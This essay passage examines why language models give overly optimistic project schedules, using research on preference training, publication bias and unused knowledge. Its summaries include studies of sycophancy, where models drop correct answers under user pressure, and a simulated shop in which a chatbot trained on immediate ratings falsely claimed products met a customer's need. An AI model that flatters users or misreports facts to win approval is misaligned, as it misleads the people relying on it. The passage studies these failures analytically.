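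The derivation can be used to estimate whether margins like these matter. With ties left out, 35.5 against 24.9 corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.35. If raters favoured short schedules to that degree, the hypothetical mean estimate would fall from 10.2 months to 9.7 at β = 1 and to 8.7 at β = 3. This shows that a modest margin can have more than a modest effect, though the conversion is rough because the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

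A more serious problem for the argument is that raters often preferred agreement when agreement was right. For valid factual claims the margin was about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A founder's hopes for a clinic are probably closest to unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and work, where the margins were 7.9, 8.6 and −1.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that even when agreement is rewarded for good reasons in a dataset, a model can learn to associate agreement in general with reward. Similarly, if raters rightly preferred short schedules for small jobs, a model could learn to give short schedules for projects that need a regulator's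 approval.

Reward models don't match raters' preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favour agreeable answers about as much as people do, but favour vague and jargon-heavy ones more. Vagueness suits an optimistic schedule because a phrase like "allow some time for approvals" doesn't commit the writer to a duration. Reward models also differ widely from one another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them abandoned a correct judgement after the user suggested a wrong answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, the rate ranged from 25% to 87%. Such differences may partly explain why Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training raises Skew in some model families and lowers it in others. Their finding counts against any claim that preference training makes models more optimistic as a rule.

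The evidence on confidence is more directly relevant, because it concerns numbers that models state. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Preference-trained models also mostly stated high confidence in their own answers, while the supervised fine-tuned models they were trained from used more of the scale.

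Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model so that it gave higher scores for high confidence only when the answer was good. A language model trained against the corrected scores was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts against the original scores. Since only the reward model differed, the comparison is good evidence that a flaw in the reward can bias a model's stated numbers without any change to the training text. But confidence in an answer is different from optimism about a project, since a model could be just as confident in an estimate of twelve months as in one of four.

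Some developers now use a language model in place of the human rater, with written criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, and chose 20, including supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small Llama model against criteria that stressed these values and compared it with versions trained against criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher in the model trained to stress them. The effect is small even though the researchers chose the values to produce it, and values drawn at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Changing the reward can also reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model on a reward computed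 from its own sampled answers, without human preferences, and the rate at which it changed its answers under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%. This shows that sycophancy responds to the reward, but not that human preferences had caused it.

### The missing measurement for schedules

No published study seems to have measured whether raters prefer short schedules. Garikaparthi recorded the durations that models state, not the durations that people reward. The evidence on agreement and confidence therefore supports the argument only by analogy, which could overstate or understate raters' preference for short schedules.

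Raters might well prefer the longer schedule, because it usually lists more steps, such as the building-control certificate and the wait for registration, and so looks more thorough. Buehler and colleagues also found that students overestimated how long other people would take. A crowdworker judging a stranger's clinic may do the same and find four months implausible. The founder who asked for the schedule is more likely to share the planner's optimism.

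The choice of rater could therefore matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training data will be more sycophantic when the person who writes a request also judges the answers, partly because that person rewards answers that match their own mistakes. If they are right, training on users' votes should lower estimates more than training on independent raters' judgements. A direct test would require both kinds of rater to judge pairs of schedules that differ in length but not in detail or tone.

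### Why missed deadlines may not correct the reward

People dislike missed deadlines, but their displeasure comes too late to make preference training penalize short schedules. Suppose a founder pays rent on empty premises for eight months after an assistant promised that her clinic would open in four. By the time she is unhappy with the schedule, a rater has already chosen it over a longer one and the developer has trained the model. She may also blame the builder or the regulator, and she never finds out how the rejected twelve-month schedule would have fared. Votes from ordinary users have the same limitation, since users also judge the answer when they read it.

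Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delaying feedback in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the full specifications of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained small Llama models on the judgements of a larger one that played the customer. In one condition the larger model judged the conversation straight away, and in the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Under immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell. In one example, the customer needed an 8K screen, and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had one when none did.

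Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models with 200 people. Those who used the model trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. For the model trained with hindsight, the ratings were 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first model and 23% with the second. The initial ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would not have known that one model served people much worse.

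This strongly supports the claim that immediate ratings can reward false promises, at least where the customer cannot check them. But the effect is easier to demonstrate in a shop, where the chatbot had the true specifications and misreported them, than in planning a clinic, where an assistant may have no true figure to misreport. The remedy, simulated hindsight, would also be harder to apply to the clinic. It removes the incentive to mislead because the assistant's promises can't influence the simulated outcome. But if the model that simulates the outcome lacks information about how long registration takes, the four-month schedule will appear to succeed, and training will reward it again.

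The reply also leaves out what raters can foresee. Someone who has opened a clinic will immediately reject a four-month schedule, and strong rejections count heavily in the reward. The delay before results are known prevents a penalty only for omissions that raters don't recognise, such as a new rule about when an application can be submitted. To that extent, the argument still relies on missing knowledge, in the raters if not in the model.

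### What the explanation predicts

If preference training is the main cause, estimates should be more optimistic after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and the difference should grow when developers train harder against the same reward. A model that was equally optimistic before preference training would be hard to reconcile with this explanation. Sycophancy in conversation follows a broadly similar pattern. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models seldom abandon an answer because a user objects, whereas all the post-trained checkpoints they tested show this behaviour.

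If preference training causes the optimism, estimates should also shift toward what the user hopes for. A founder who hopes to open a clinic in March should get an earlier date than one who describes the same clinic but hopes for September. If both get the same date, that would be evidence against sycophancy toward a stated wish, but the model could still have a general lean toward pleasing answers.

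Finally, the optimism should persist when the user adds facts such as the usual wait for registration, because the reward for pleasing answers remains, though the derivation implies that it should shrink. If the facts reduce the starting model's probability for six months from 0.3 to 0.02, the same reward advantage still multiplies the odds of the short answer by e, but training lowers the mean estimate by only 0.2 months instead of 1.4. The facts may also reduce the reward advantage, since a rater who reads them can see that the short schedule doesn't account for them. A large optimistic error that persists after the user has supplied good figures would therefore require a strong reward for short answers, very hard training, or a model that does not take the figures into account.

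## The case that training text leaves out delays and failures

A model could propose a four-month schedule for the clinic even if raters had never compared its answers. In the first stage of training, it learns how often people write about an outcome, which can differ greatly from how often the outcome occurs. If people write about their successes more often than their delays, a model that has learned the text perfectly will still overestimate how well projects go. On this view, optimism can arise without a reward for pleasing answers or a fault in the training method, because the error is already in the text.

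### From what happens to what people write

In a hypothetical world, 30% of small building projects finish on time, and someone writes up 90% of the on-time projects but only 33% of the late ones. Of 1,000 projects, 300 finish on time, and 270 of these are written up. The other 700 finish late, and 231 of these are written up. Someone who read all 501 accounts would find that 54% of the projects in them had finished on time.

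A base model trained on the accounts arrives at the same figure. Training penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If a share s of the accounts report an on-time finish and the model gives that outcome a probability q, the average penalty is

−s × ln(q) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest when q = s. If s is 0.54, a model that gives 54% has an average penalty of 0.69, while a model that gives the true rate of 30% has one of 0.81. Training would therefore move a model that started at the true rate away from 30% and toward 54%.

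The effect is easier to see in odds:

odds in the text = odds in the world × (share of successes written up / share of failures written up)

In the example, the true odds of finishing on time are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the ratio of the two shares is 2.7. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.17, or a probability of 54%. The shares affect this result only through their ratio. If people wrote up just 1% of late projects and 1% of punctual ones, the accounts would be scarce but unbiased. A model trained on them might be badly wrong about any one kind of project, but the accounts would not consistently bias its estimates towards optimism.

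Preference training also multiplies odds, and in the earlier example it lowered the mean estimate from 10.2 months to 8.8. If on-time clinics take six months and late ones take twelve, the write-up filter lowers the mean by the same amount. Readers therefore can't tell which explanation is right from the size of a model's error.

### How strong the filter is in research

The best measurements of how failures are filtered out of text come from scientific research, where a null result, one that fails to support the hypothesis, corresponds to a late project. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and found that 84% reported full or partial support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. In *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and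 countries* (2012), Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers and found that the share reporting support had risen by over 22% between 1990 and 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* gives the figures for those two years as 70% and 86%, and adds that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. Negative results became a smaller share of a growing literature, and a model that learns proportions from that literature would learn this reduced share.

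A high share of positive results doesn't prove that negative ones are missing, because researchers may test hypotheses they have good reason to believe. Measuring how many negative results are missing requires a list of studies that includes the ones nobody wrote up.

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list to trace what became of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They were run by TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass peer review. Researchers had written up 96% of the experiments with strong results but only 35% of those with null results, a ratio of 2.7, as in the hypothetical example. Counting only strong and null results, strong results made up 65% of the experiments (91 of 139) but 84% of the write-ups (87 of 104).

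Most of these results were lost before they reached journal editors. Once researchers had written up a study, its result had no significant relationship with whether it was published. Franco and colleagues also classified emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had given priority to other work. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, so only their positive results entered the literature. The owner of a clinic that is behind schedule has even less reason to write about the delay, since nobody's career depends on publishing such an account.

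*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) reports a much larger gap between ordinary psychology papers and registered reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 in the ordinary papers and 0.79 in the registered reports. If selective reporting alone produced this difference, researchers would have to report positive results about 30 times as readily as negative ones, which is hard to believe when Franco and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.7. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports may also contain fewer false positives, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

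Other comparisons give smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites two studies that compared preregistered psychology papers with ordinary ones. Positive results made up 64% of the preregistered papers and 79% of the ordinary ones in the first study, and 48% and 66% in the second. If the preregistered papers show the true rate of positive results, both gaps imply that positive results were about 2.1 times as likely to be published as null ones. The real ratio may be higher, because researchers can register a plan and still leave a null result unpublished. For antidepressants, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive trials are published but only 48% of negative ones, a ratio of 2.0.

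So a ratio between two and three is a reasonable guess for research. If on-time projects were likewise written up two to three times as often as late ones, a true on-time rate of 30% would appear as 46% to 56% in the written record. But none of these studies measured schedules, and the ratio for building work could be larger, smaller or even below one.

### Waiting that nobody describes

Many delays are so ordinary that nobody counts them as failures. A clinic manager who waits nine weeks for an examination couch is unlikely to publish an article about it. The supplier's lead time appears in an email, and next year it will be different. People who fit out clinics learn about such delays from experience and tell one another. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) describes the equivalent in science, where senior researchers remember many failed attempts and pass on the lessons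 through mentoring and conversation rather than in papers.

Leaving out waiting time affects a schedule differently from leaving out failures. The model may have learned the right duration for every task that people describe but have no figure for the waiting between tasks. If the tasks take four months and the waiting takes eight, the model can estimate every task correctly and still give a total that is a third of the true time.

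The claim is weaker where an official body or a supplier publishes waiting times, as CQC and Experity do, because the model's training text may well include them. These figures are less useful for estimating this year's queue at a particular office, and they cannot help with rules that changed after the training text ended, such as CQC's 2026 rule on building-control certificates.

### Copying the planner's optimism

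Plans also outnumber records of how long the work took. The founder of a clinic writes a schedule when she applies for a loan or negotiates a lease, because the lender and landlord want to know when she will open. Once the clinic is running, nobody asks her when each step actually happened.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far plans outnumber results in medicine, where a public registry describes a trial's design before the trial starts. In a typical pool of about 10,000 registered trials, an automated web search found results of any kind for about 2,000. Many of the others were probably still running, so they can't all be counted as trials that never report results. But a model's training text about those 10,000 trials would still contain about five plans for every trial with a result.

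The imbalance would do no harm if plans were accurate, but the psychology students in the study by Buehler and colleagues underestimated how long their theses would take, with an e of −0.49. A model that reproduced their predictions perfectly would have the same e, even though it had learned the text correctly. If asked for a clinic's schedule, it would likewise copy the planner's error.

This optimism comes from text but not from a lack of knowledge, because the same model might also have read the students' submission dates and be able to state them. A better record of failures would not remove the problem, because an archive of every plan and every outcome would still be full of optimistic plans. Imitation could even lengthen an estimate if the model imitated onlookers, who tend to overestimate how long other people take. The wording of a request may determine whether a model recalls outcomes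 or imitates planners or onlookers. A model would show signs of imitation if it answered "How long did clinics like this take to open?" with twelve months and "Write a schedule for this clinic" with four.

### Lee's argument and the evidence from registries

Lee applies the argument about missing failures to science as a whole. The published literature consists mostly of positive results, so a model trained on it learns a distorted picture in which most experiments succeed, and may then misjudge which lines of research are worth pursuing. Lee cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions of reactions. That work shows that failures contain useful information, but not that a model trained without them overestimates success. Lee acknowledges that the paper has no empirical validation, and proposes experiments instead.

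One experiment Lee proposes would give several models the opening details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask each for a probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Lee expects the models to give high probabilities to trials that failed. But Lee's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, is poorly suited to finding optimism. It equals the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so a model that raised every estimate by 20 points would get the same score. Lee would also look at the probabilities for failed trials alone, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives some failures a high probability. A more direct measure is the average stated probability minus the share of trials that succeeded.

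*DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a base rate for that comparison. Of 14,451 recent Phase II and III drug trials with posted results, 50.45% missed their primary objectives. An average forecast of 65% success for these trials would be about 15 points too high. The base rate may also be too favourable, since it leaves out trials that never posted results. Text could also mislead a model in the opposite direction. Lee repeats the widely cited figure that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. A drug usually has to get through several trials, so a model that applied this figure to a single trial would be far too pessimistic.

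Wang and colleagues came close to running Lee's experiment. They asked models 1,462 questions about trials whose results were not published until after a cut-off date. On the more recent set, GPT-5 predicted whether trials would meet an endpoint, the measure of success fixed in advance, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. Guessing gives 50%, and a small neural network trained on past trials reached 68%. On whether a treatment would do significantly better than its comparator, GPT-5 scored 74% and the best simple method 73%. Models evidently have less knowledge of trial outcomes than their general ability would suggest. But balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so these scores don't show whether GPT-5 predicted success too often.

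Some newer evidence counts against a large bias. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' cut-off dates. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its average absolute error was 0.098 standard deviations of the outcome, against 0.122 for a forecast based on the average result of the other papers. Astra's forecasts were therefore at most 0.098 standard deviations too favourable on average, since the average error in one direction cannot exceed the average absolute error. The true figure is probably much smaller, because for five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

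Vivalt could check forecasts only for studies whose results had come out. If researchers had left disappointing results unwritten, she would have been testing the models against the same kind of filtered record they had learned from, and she could not have seen the bias. In the hypothetical example, a model that gave every project a 54% chance of finishing on time would look calibrated against the 501 written accounts, and only someone who had tracked all 1,000 projects could see that it was optimistic.

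A filter on publication matters less for students' exercises, where researchers can compare predictions with both right and wrong steps. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would complete the next step of a problem correctly. Its estimates were too high by 32.5 percentage points on average, and by 46.8 points when the prompt included more context. They were also almost unrelated to which steps the learners got right. Worked solutions in textbooks mostly show correct steps, so a model trained on them might be expected to make this error. But GPT-4.1 has also been post-trained as an assistant, so the result fits either explanation. The larger error with more context is also hard to explain with a simple version of the missing-knowledge view.

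### Why famous overruns may not help

Overruns are widely reported. Newspapers may follow a late railway for years, and Flyvbjerg has spent much of his career publishing figures on large projects that run over budget and finish late. A model trained on such text should predict overruns, and may overestimate them.

That may be right for railways. If journalists write about late railways more than punctual ones, the ratio in the odds formula falls below one, and the text makes delays look more common than they are. But newspapers rarely report on a clinic that opens eight months late. Estimating the founder's chances requires a count of how many small clinics opened on time and how many opened late, and a thousand articles about one disastrous railway describe only that project. Under the text explanation, a model could therefore be pessimistic about railways and optimistic about clinics.

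This reply explains why a model might lack the rates for particular kinds of project, but not why it would fail to apply the general lesson that projects take longer than their planners expect. Many people have written about the planning fallacy, as this is called, since 1977. A model could apply the lesson without any information about clinics. Multiplying a planner's estimate by 1.6, the average overrun among the students in the thesis study, would turn four months into more than six. If a model can state the lesson and still answers "four months", missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the optimistic estimate.

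### Predictions about base models, thin records and base rates

If training text is the main cause, base models should already be optimistic, before any rater has influenced them. Post-training might strengthen or weaken the tendency. Results so far are mixed. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models they compared but increased optimism in all four Llama pairs.

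The errors should also depend on what gets written down. They should be largest for kinds of projects where people write about successes much more often than failures, and for those with many published plans but few published outcomes, since a model then learns mostly from the plans. They should be smaller, or become pessimistic, where complete figures are published or where most of the coverage is about disasters. Lee proposes a related test of whether models make larger errors in medical fields with stronger publication bias.

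Accurate base rates should correct an estimate that is wrong only because the model lacked them. If the founder adds that comparable clinics took a median of twelve months to open, the model should raise its estimate most of the way from four months to twelve. Lee's proposal to put records of failed trials in the prompt relies on the same idea. If the model is imitating human planners, it should adjust less, because the students remained optimistic even after recalling past delays. An estimate that stayed at four months would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that the model was missing a figure, but the model could still have learned from text to plan as people do.

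## The case that models know about delays but do not apply what they know

A founder who asks an assistant how long registration with the Care Quality Commission takes may be told, correctly, to allow several months. If she then asks for a schedule for opening her clinic, the same assistant may give her four months from lease to first patient, with no time for registration. On this view, the model learned about the delay from its training text but did not apply it to the schedule, so a fuller record of delays in that text would change little.

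In 2023, ChatGPT could already state the general lesson about overruns. *Does ChatGPT have Theory of Mind?* (2023) includes a question about whether the actual price of a man's kitchen remodel will be about the same as his estimate or higher. ChatGPT chose higher, and explained that people overlook labour costs, materials and unforeseen problems. This is a single answer about cost, and the question comes close to suggesting it by offering "higher" as one of two options. A test of whether ChatGPT applies what it knows would also have asked it to draw up the man's budget.

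### Inert ideas and the curriculum committee

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained in *The Aims of Education* (1929) about "inert ideas", which pupils take in without using them, testing them or combining them in new ways. Psychologists later reproduced the problem experimentally. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim weak rays from several directions, but many students saw this only after a hint that the story might help, even though the hint contained no information about tumours or rays.

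Kahneman's curriculum committee is the best-known case of planners not applying what they know. The committee's expert knew of no similar team that had finished in under seven years, yet nobody in the group, including him, estimated more than 30 months. For a 30-month estimate, e is ln(30/84), or −1.03, against the seven-year minimum, and −1.16 against the eight years the team actually took. In Flyvbjerg's account, each member wrote an estimate on a slip of paper, so the expert was probably not just agreeing with his colleagues.

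Recalling how long past work took may not be enough to prevent an optimistic estimate. Flyvbjerg notes that errors of judgement remain compelling even to people who are fully aware of them. In experiments by Buehler and colleagues, students remained optimistic even after recalling past assignments. A model might likewise introduce a schedule by writing that approvals are slow, and then allow no time for them.

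### How a model could leave out a delay it knows about

A language model writes a schedule one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the request and on what the model has written so far. The question "How long does registration take?" uses the same words as most texts that give registration times, but a request for a clinic schedule may not mention registration at all. If the schedule has already moved from fitting out the premises to hiring staff, a wait for the regulator may not be a likely next line, so the model may leave out a delay that it would report if asked directly.

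The usual format of a plan could also lead models to leave out delays they know about. A typical plan lists tasks, each with a number of weeks and someone responsible. Waiting isn't assigned to anyone, so it tends to be left out. A model that has learned this format may omit the wait for approvals even if it could explain, when asked, that they take months. This is close to the argument that models copy the optimism of human planners, except that here the model has also learned how long projects really take.

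A model may also state all the relevant facts but combine them incorrectly. Suppose building work takes three months, registration takes four, and the registration application must include a certificate that the founder can get only when the building work ends. A model could state all of this correctly and still schedule the two steps at the same time, giving an estimate of four months instead of seven.

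Failures like these can make a schedule optimistic without any wish to please, because leaving out a necessary wait usually shortens the total. Suppose opening a clinic takes four months of work and four separate two-month waits, twelve months in all. If a model includes each wait 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of its schedules are complete (0.8⁴). The average is 10.4 months, and no schedule is longer than twelve. But a model can also make a schedule too long by failing to use what it knows, for example that hiring can go on during the building work. For this view to explain optimism, models have to overlook waits more often than they overlook ways of saving time.

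### Facts that models hold but do not state

A model may hold a fact but fail to produce it when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. Some scoring methods used only the probabilities the model gives to text. Another used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

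The probe ranked the answers better for every model and every type of question, by a relative 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. For example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

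Models were also better at checking answers than at producing them. If the same holds for plans, a founder might learn more by asking "Does this schedule need time for registration?" than by asking for a schedule. But most of the facts in this study were harder to draw out than inert knowledge, which a model can state when asked. They were also obscure, unlike the general fact that permits take time.

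Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in medicine in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 98.2%, but the model's written answers caught only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). They describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

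The real gap is probably much smaller. The two percentages measure different things, since the first describes a ranking and the second a share of hazards caught. Basu and colleagues also counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain keywords, and they acknowledge that a better search raises 45.1% to 72.9%. The probe's score may be too high as well. One physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those contained hazards, while the other half were real patient messages, of which only 6% did. A probe that could tell only which half a case came from would already have an AUROC of

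½ × (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83

The researchers also tried to correct the model by pushing its internal activity toward the pattern it had when it caught a hazard. In the most successful attempt, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught. A trained probe can apparently find information that the model does not readily use in its answers. Probe results are therefore weak evidence that a model "knows" about delays in a way that would help a founder.

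### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model write out the relevant reasoning just before it acted. They used a *bandit task*, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and tries to collect as much as possible. A good strategy has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does this by giving each button a score, in a common version

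average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After ten presses, the second term is 0.96 for a button pressed five times and 2.15 for one pressed once. For an untried button it is infinite, so the rule tries every button before it repeats any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it still pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The correct answer was in the text the model had just written, so it did not need to recall anything.

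The failure may be narrower than it appears from the numbers. By the paper's definitions, the greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button remains untried, so the model mainly failed to try new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it press every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB rule. A smaller model, Gemma2 2B, had a different weakness, which is closer to following the conventions of a plan. When one button appeared many times in the record of earlier presses, the model chose it 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, which suggests that larger models are less prone to copying patterns this way. All these models date from 2024.

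*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied much newer systems. Most of them quickly pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol, included for comparison, reasons before it answers. Each system chose the next action in situations from household simulations, customer service and other tasks. In separate requests, it answered factual questions about the same situation, such as whether its last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

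That range is mostly a result of how well these systems read, so it isn't strong evidence of unused knowledge. They answered all the questions correctly in 83% to 94% of situations, so about that share of their errors would follow correct reading even if reading had no effect on the choice of action. A better measure of the gap is how often they chose the wrong action after answering every question correctly, which was 10% to 21% of the time. Even some of those errors may have come from facts that the questions did not cover.

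To rule that out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the correct action. The table gives the percentage of correct actions in three conditions, where a system received the full record of events, only the facts, or the full record plus its own earlier answers about the facts.

| System | Full record | Facts alone | Full record with its own answers |
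|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, a commercial fast system | 79.1 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 79.7 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 92.8 | 100.0 | 93.1 |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could find the facts and could apply the rules, but often failed when they had to do both at once. Adding their own answers removed most of the errors, even though those answers contained only information already in the record. GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost nothing from this, because most of its errors came from misreading a fact. That result weakens the argument that assistants fail to combine what they know, since many now reason before they answer. But a clinic schedule requires more facts than these exercises, and nobody gives the model the rules.

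Other systems made different errors. Clef, a fast system from Cloudflare, often acted on facts that were true but irrelevant, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. In household tasks, giving JEV the relevant facts added 5.3 points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, added 16.3. In a clinic schedule, the equivalent error would be to leave out registration as a step even though the model has information about how long it takes.

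Li and colleagues also changed single entries in customer records so that company policy required a different action. Four strong systems answered every question about the changed records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. Similarly, an assistant could summarise a new registration rule that a founder pastes into her request and still give her the old schedule.

In all these tasks the facts were in the prompt, but a model planning a clinic also has to draw on what it learned in training. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) comes closer to that situation because it tests the same learned association with a direct question and in a decision. The direct question might be which of two nationalities is more associated with the Holi festival, and the decision might be which of two equally experienced people should give a talk about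 it, with "either" as a third option. The post-trained version of Gemma-2-9B picked the associated identity in 89% of the direct questions but only 26% of the decisions.

The model clearly had the knowledge, but whether it should have used it is less clear. Someone who knows where Holi comes from may still think it unfair to choose a speaker by nationality. A model writing a schedule has no comparable reason to ignore the wait for registration, unless it takes the request to be about hours of work. The gap between answers to direct questions and decisions also appeared in all four base models that Floro and Benedetto tested, at 32 to 56 percentage points, so it does not depend on post-training.

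### Tests that involve delays

None of these studies tests schedules. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) comes closest to testing friction, with a simulation in which four models managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 a unit and arrived the following week, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from signs like longer waits for a berth, and write down what they believed each week before placing an order.

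The models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Even so, two of the four models ended with higher costs than a simple rule that ignores all warning signs. In the scenarios with long port congestion, the importer ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly diagnosed a problem. Deb and Krishnan point out that the rate of shortages is this high partly because the problems that are easiest to notice are also the hardest to manage.

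Their results are also evidence against assuming that unused knowledge leads to optimism. The two models with the worst overall results ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, but apparently spent too much on protection, judging by their records. Other failures came from ordering too little and too late. In a different supply-chain simulation, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that model agents, like people, gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. This is a failure to plan around a delivery time, but it distorts order sizes and has no consistent effect on a completion date.

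*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test closer to scheduling. A model has to say what percentage of the available time to allocate to a project, first without further information and then with a figure for how far similar projects overran. A model whose answer hardly changes is classed as prone to the planning fallacy. But because the prompt supplies the overrun figure, the test cannot show whether the model already knew that such projects overrun but did not use that knowledge in its first answer.

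A direct test would be to ask a model how long registration takes, have it schedule the clinic in a separate conversation, and compare the two answers. No published study seems to have done this. Garikaparthi's results give some reason to think models do use what they know about durations, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o seem to have relied on human task times even when estimating their own speed, where those times were misleading. But those questions were about a single duration, so the models did not have to remember that a wait existed.

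### Why this view blurs the dispute

Suppose the founder adds that registration usually takes four months, and the assistant's schedule grows from four months to eight. The model may have lacked the figure, or it may have had it and needed only a reminder, just as JEV's accuracy rose from 79% to 97% when it was given its own answers. A successful correction is therefore evidence that the model was not using the fact, but it does not show that the model lacked it. Asking the model for its own figure before it plans would help distinguish these cases, because the user would not yet have supplied one.

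The difference matters more to a developer than to the founder, who gets a better schedule either way. Adding more records of delays to the training text would help a model that lacks this information, but a model that can already state it would benefit little and would instead need practice in applying what it knows. In the bandit task, supervised fine-tuning on examples of the UCB rule being applied brought even Gemma2 2B close to the rule's performance, so developers can train a model to use a method. For clinics, the equivalent would be example schedules that include the waits.

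The wish to please could also explain why the knowledge goes unused. A direct answer about registration times offers little chance to please anyone, but a short schedule is good news. If raters preferred schedules that left out the wait, preference training could make such schedules more common without changing the answer to the direct question. The model's knowledge would then fit the definition of inert knowledge, even though the reward was the cause. The gap that Floro and Benedetto found in base models suggests that knowledge can go unused without such a reward, but the reward could still make the problem worse.

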